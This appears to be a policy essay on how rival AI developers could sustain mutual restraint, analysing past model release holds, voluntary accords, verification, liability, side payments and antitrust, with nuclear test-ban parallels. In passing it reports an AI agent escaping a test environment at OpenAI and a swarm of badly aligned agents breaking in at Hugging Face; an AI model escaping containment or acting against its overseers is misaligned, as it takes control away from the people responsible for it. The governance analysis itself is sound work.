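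This case comes closest to two developers holding back at the same time. Each also knows something about the other's system, because both have publicised what their unreleased models can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But this is a contest over who deploys first only if each would release its model once the other had taken the risk of going first. Some of the staff Mills interviewed seem to think the models are too dangerous to release whatever a rival does, but the executives who will make the decision may disagree.

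Mills also describes a proposal for the companies to keep their best models to themselves and sell products built with them. A company that could earn most of the income that way would have little reason to concede.

Anthropic's spokesperson also mentioned a delay in training. Amodei said on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the aim was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects. It was not responding to any particular incident.

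Anthropic's six-week pause delayed development, so it belongs to the contest over who stops first, but it was too short to count as a concession. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much, although one day's share price is weak evidence.

### Comparing the holds

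None of the completed cases involved two developers that each had a finished system and waited for the other to release. Anthropic came closest in 2022, but its rival was rushing. The cases therefore provide no test of the prediction that mutual restraint ends sooner when developers lose more by waiting. But they suggest that one developer's hold gives little protection once somebody else can build the same thing, because the other may not share its reasons for waiting.

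Holds with a public start and end have become shorter. GPT-2's lasted 264 days, Mythos Preview's 63, and Astra's 27 from the August announcement to the first release. Stronger competition could explain the trend, but there are only three cases, and OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019.

The known cases are also probably not typical. The public learned of Anthropic's first hold only when it was over, and of Facebook's app years after Facebook had built it. Outsiders wouldn't know if several developers had built dangerous systems and never released them, so the record probably understates how often restraint lasts. It may also overstate how often safety was the reason, since a company whose model is late or disappointing would prefer to attribute the delay to caution.

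| What the developer held back | Dates | Stated reason | What rivals had | Cost of waiting | What ended the hold | Most like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's full GPT-2 | Feb–Nov 2019 | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Public copy from August | Small; not a product | Planned stages; no strong evidence of misuse | Neither |
| Google's chatbots | Jan 2020–Mar 2023 | Safety, bias, reputation | ChatGPT from Nov 2022 | Lost lead and researchers | ChatGPT's success | Waiting game that became preemption |
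| Anthropic's first Claude | Spring 2022–Mar 2023 | Safety research; not speeding up AI | ChatGPT from Nov 2022 | Chance to be first | Smaller gap after ChatGPT | Contest over who deploys first, on one side only |
| Google's and Facebook's face search | From 2011 (Google) | Misuse (Google) | Clearview AI, by 2020 | Unknown | Clearview bypassed it; neither giant followed | Neither |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Apr 7–Jun 9, 2026 | Time to fix software flaws | GPT-5.5 nearly level by May | Wider sales; up to $100 million in credits | New safeguards, with rivals close | Neither at first, then preemption |
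| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jun 12–Jul 1, 2026 | Government order on national security | Models that could find the same flaws | Up to 19 days of sales | Government lifted the order | Neither |
| OpenAI's Astra | Aug 7–Sep 3, 2026 | Hacking ability; weak internal security | Fable 5 on general sale | Delayed research; extra computing | Stronger safeguards | Safety delay within a preemption game |
| Strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Reported Nov 2026 | Staff doubt that anyone can control them | Each other's unreleased models | Lost sales, reduced by internal use | Still held in late November | Unclear |

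## Which arrangements could make mutual restraint last?

Until the autumn of 2026, AI developers that held back a system did so on their own or because a government ordered them to. In September, the heads of the leading American companies began to say publicly that they wanted to slow down together. By early December, they had made several proposals but committed to very little.

### What the developers have promised

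Many of their employees had already asked for a way to slow down. In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to do so. It describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, signed it.

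On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
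- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay the same day (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026). Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all of them, disagreed. His advice was to "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

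On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). None of these limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop it. President Trump called the accord morally binding, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

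OpenAI went further on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4.

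| Date (2026) | Statement | What it commits anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei's essay | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators |
| September 12–13 | Endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Nothing specific |
| September 29 | White House accord | Six companies will set up controls, audits and board oversight, voluntarily |
| November 30 | OpenAI's capability limits | Nothing specific until developers agree on the limits |
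| December 4 | Kaplan's reply | Anthropic offers to work on shared measures |

The accord set no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. However, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

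After the September statements, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2. None of this broke a promise, since Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training, but it gives no sign that the statements had slowed anyone down.

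### Checking whether rivals have slowed down

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, faster news that a rival has stopped or cheated usually makes restraint easier, because companies can gain less before the news arrives. Outside evaluators could provide that news. Anthropic's decision to admit them, even if its rivals don't, means it would lose less by stopping first, because its rivals would find out sooner, but it does not protect Anthropic from a rival that cheats in secret.

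Verification adds less when developers compete to deploy first, because everyone can see a release. Rivals cannot see whether a developer has a system ready, but if deploying first brings an advantage, revealing that a system is ready could start a rush. Evaluators would therefore do better to report whether a company has kept its promises than how close it is to its next release.

Developers who agree to limits also need something to measure. OpenAI favors perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining but before further training for particular tasks. A lower score means better predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but notes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in that time came from later stages of training,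 so a limit set at a score slightly better than GPT-4's would have allowed nearly all of it. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that perplexity as a measure leaves out reinforcement learning and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

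Computing power would be a poor substitute measure. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that number as its threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computers between uses. The last measure may be the most useful for checking a pause, since a company that stopped training would have to use its computers for something else or leave them idle.

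METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to inform rivals without helping them. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on it, but rivals would still have to trust METR's judgement. METR also found that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so even a full inspection could produce false alarms like those that set off price wars among the railroads.

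### Stopping on the same date

If all developers stop on an agreed date, none has to stop first. But each may still prefer to continue until it has proof that the others have stopped, and each has a reason to hurry before that date.

A date also preserves the leader's advantage. A limit on capability, such as the one OpenAI proposes, lets the others catch up while the leader waits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. The leader should therefore prefer a date, and developers that are behind should prefer a limit. But a date is much easier to define, because developers do not yet agree on how to measure capability.

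The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is an example of rivals stopping on a common date. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to testing, having just finished a series of tests. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed at the end of September. By then, the two Western governments had offered to stop for a year from October 31, when talks on a treaty would begin in Geneva.

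All three countries tested heavily before the deadline. In the last seven weeks, the United States set off more than thirty nuclear explosions in Nevada, some of them tiny. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. President Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but he chose not to resume testing. When the American promise expired at the end of 1959, Eisenhower said the country was free to test again but would announce it first. Even without that formal commitment, nobody in the moratorium tested a full weapon for another twenty months.

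Each side could detect large explosions above ground by their radioactive debris and pressure waves. Small underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and the negotiators argued for years about inspections. At Los Alamos, American scientists secretly conducted about 35 experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of high explosive.

The Soviet Union was secretly preparing to resume nuclear testing. On July 10, 1961, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told weapons scientists that the tests would start that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. The government announced its decision on August 30 and began testing two days later. It carried out more than fifty tests in a little over two months, including the largest explosion ever made.

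The American government therefore knew about the first test almost at once, but Soviet scientists had already had at least seven weeks to prepare. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. An AI developer could gain a similar head start by preparing data, software and computers during a pause. An agreement could reduce this advantage by requiring a period of notice before anyone resumed, especially if evaluators looked for preparations as well as training runs.

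The nuclear testing moratorium ended because resuming tests had become more valuable and nothing in the arrangement had raised the penalty for doing so, not because anyone was caught cheating. France, which had never joined, began testing in 1960. Relations between the superpowers worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May, and again during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Soviet military leaders and weapons designers also had new bombs they wanted to test.

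The narrower treaty that the three countries signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect them without inspectors on the others' territory. It allowed underground tests, so weapons designers could continue their work. A country could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and the American government promised the Senate that it would stay ready to resume the banned tests. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since, although France and China, which refused to sign, continued for years.

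The closest AI equivalent to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would be an agreement not to release certain systems to the public. Developers could easily observe a breach, and they would lose less by waiting because they could still use the systems internally. But the treaty did little to slow weapons development, because testing moved underground, and a ban on releases could likewise fail to slow the race to build more powerful systems. An AI agreement may also be harder to sustain. The superpowers already had large arsenals and gained little from any single test, whereas an AI developer that cheated might gain a lasting lead.

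### Making the first developer pay for harm

Liability makes developers pay for damage their systems cause. Suppose again that two developers each lose $10 million a month by holding back, but deploying first is worth $60 million more than deploying second, so both hurry. Under a new liability law, the first to deploy has a 5 percent chance of having to pay $2 billion, while the second can avoid that risk by learning from the first's mistakes. Deploying first now adds $100 million in expected damages, so deploying second is worth $40 million more. The rush becomes a war of attrition, and in the mixed equilibrium restraint lasts two months on average.

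Liability for accidents during training and testing would also make racing more expensive, which would shorten a contest over who stops first. Few other measures improve safety in both contests.

The effect on deployment depends on making the first developer pay more than the second. If both expect the same damages, the order of release still doesn't affect what each pays, although either may now decide that the system isn't worth releasing at all. Nuclear power shows how damages can be spread this way. Since 1975, American law has required reactor operators to share the cost of a serious accident at any one reactor once the damage exceeds the responsible operator's insurance. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another, but it would weaken the extra penalty for going first.

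Liability is weakest against the worst disasters. A company worth $1 trillion loses no more in an accident that causes $10 trillion of damage than in one that causes $1 trillion. No court could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. Tan's proposal to take a deposit in advance avoids the need to collect afterward, but the deposit would have to be so large that only the richest companies could afford it. Courts also take years to decide who caused an accident, and a developer that expects a lasting lead within months may give little weight to the risk of liability.

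### Paying a rival to hold back

A developer that is behind has little reason to accept a pause that keeps it behind. The leader could change this by sharing its technology or profits.

Suppose the leader's business is worth 88 and its rival's is worth 12 if both stop now. If they race on, they face a 50 percent chance of a disaster that ruins both. If they avoid it, the market grows to 150 and the rival's share rises to 30 percent. The expected value of racing is therefore 52.5 for the leader and 22.5 for the rival. The rival refuses a simple pause, because 12 is less than 22.5. But both do better than by racing if they pause and the leader transfers 18 to the rival, which leaves the leader with 70 and the rival with 30. Any transfer that leaves the rival with between 22.5 and 47.5 would also work.

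The deal is more likely to last if the leader can cut off what it shares. If the leader hands over its methods, the rival can keep them and start racing again from a stronger position. Suppose racing with those methods would give the rival 45 percent of the larger market. Racing is now worth 33.75 to the rival, more than the 30 it gets from keeping the deal, so it has reason to break the deal. If the leader instead shares revenue, or lets the rival use its systems through the leader's own computers, it can end the arrangement as soon as the rival resumes racing. Racing is then still worth only 22.5 to the rival, so the rival keeps the deal.

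The history of nuclear technology is a reason for caution. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use in the 1950s, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear explosion in 1974. But compensation helped hold price cartels together, and the vitamin producers paid it in a way that let them stop at any time.

If a government paid for restraint instead, it would have to demand proof that companies were holding back, since outside money can also prolong a race, as the airlines' strike pact suggests. It would also need to avoid rewarding companies that threaten to build something dangerous just to be paid to stop.

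### Showing a rival that restraint is sincere

No court can enforce a deal between governments, so each has to judge whether the other means to keep it. A signal of that intention is convincing only if a country that planned to race would be unwilling to send it.

The RAND model's numbers can illustrate this. A country that puts the shared harm from catastrophe at 10 gets 50 if both race and 70 if it races while its rival holds back, so it would give up as much as 20 to persuade its rival to hold back. A country that puts the harm at 30 gets 30 if both race and 60 if both hold back, so it would give up as much as 30. Only the second country would therefore make a gesture that meant losing 25, such as closing an expensive data center, and the gesture would show that it was sincere. But it would be left with 35, only 5 more than if both had raced.

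Inspection could also show that a country is sincere, with less sacrifice. A sincere country might lose only 2 by accepting inspection, while a country that meant to cheat would lose the secrecy its plan depended on. The best signals are therefore those that interfere with racing. A speech in favor of slowing down reveals little, because either kind of country could give one and lose almost nothing.

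The same test applies to companies. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. That was a real disadvantage, but a company that planned to race would have faced about the same one. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. This is stronger evidence of willingness to stop, although the company had its own reasons to fix the problem and the pause was temporary. Embedded evaluators meet the test best, provided they have enough access and independence to expose a company that breaks its word.

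### Requiring restraint by law

Voluntary promises tend to weaken when keeping them would hurt the company. The clearest example came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. The White House accord has no penalty for a company that drops its commitments in the same way. A law could prevent this by taking the decision away from developers, so that none has to concede.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, argues that requiring companies to publish their safety practices is no longer enough. It also says Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Trump, by contrast, said after signing the accord that companies should police themselves.

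The American government had already held back models. Besides the order that took Fable 5 offline, officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune describes a process with few rules and little transparency. The government can stop a release quickly this way, but developers cannot plan for such interventions without knowing what would trigger them. A company might also hope to win an exemption by lobbying, or suspect that a rival had done so. Published standards that applied to every developer would reduce both problems.

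A joint slowdown without a law authorizing it could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court would not accept a defense that treated competition itself as unreasonable.

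Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages developers from working together on safety, and the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Sharing safety methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. Companies can also adopt limits independently, as Pachocki suggested, but a court might still infer an agreement if they had discussed the limits beforehand.

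Governments can solve this problem. The Defense Production Act lets the US government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could also write a specific exemption for AI safety. Either measure would protect developers only under American law, so they might still face cases in Europe and elsewhere.

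### Competitors outside the agreement

Even a perfectly enforced agreement could serve the companies that made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A pause would protect the leader's position, and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Cartels have often tried to keep out new competitors, so the suspicion is reasonable. OpenAI acknowledges in its own proposal that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

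An agreement can be designed to give less protection to companies already at the frontier. It could apply only to systems above a capability limit set by an independent body, leaving smaller companies free to catch up. But newcomers would have to stop at the limit too, or the agreement would soon fail, so some protection for the leading companies is hard to avoid.

Chinese developers and open-weight models raise the opposite worry, that those outside the agreement would gain too much. However the companies in an agreement spread their slowdown, they cannot delay the frontier by more than their lead. Suppose they are six months ahead and advance at half speed while an outsider continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after a year, when the companies have made six months of progress instead of twelve, so they have delayed the frontier by six months. If they stopped completely, the outsider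 would catch up after six months, and the delay would again be six months.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and argues that coordinated pacing need not give up America's lead. Estimates of the lead over open-weight models range from about three to ten months. With a lead that short, an agreement among American companies could not provide the extra year or two if outsiders kept advancing at the same speed.

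They might not if they depend on imitating the leaders' released systems or cannot get enough advanced chips. But if they advance mainly through their own research, any slowdown of more than a few months would require Amodei's third step, an agreement that includes China. For open-weight models, that agreement would have to come before the models are released.
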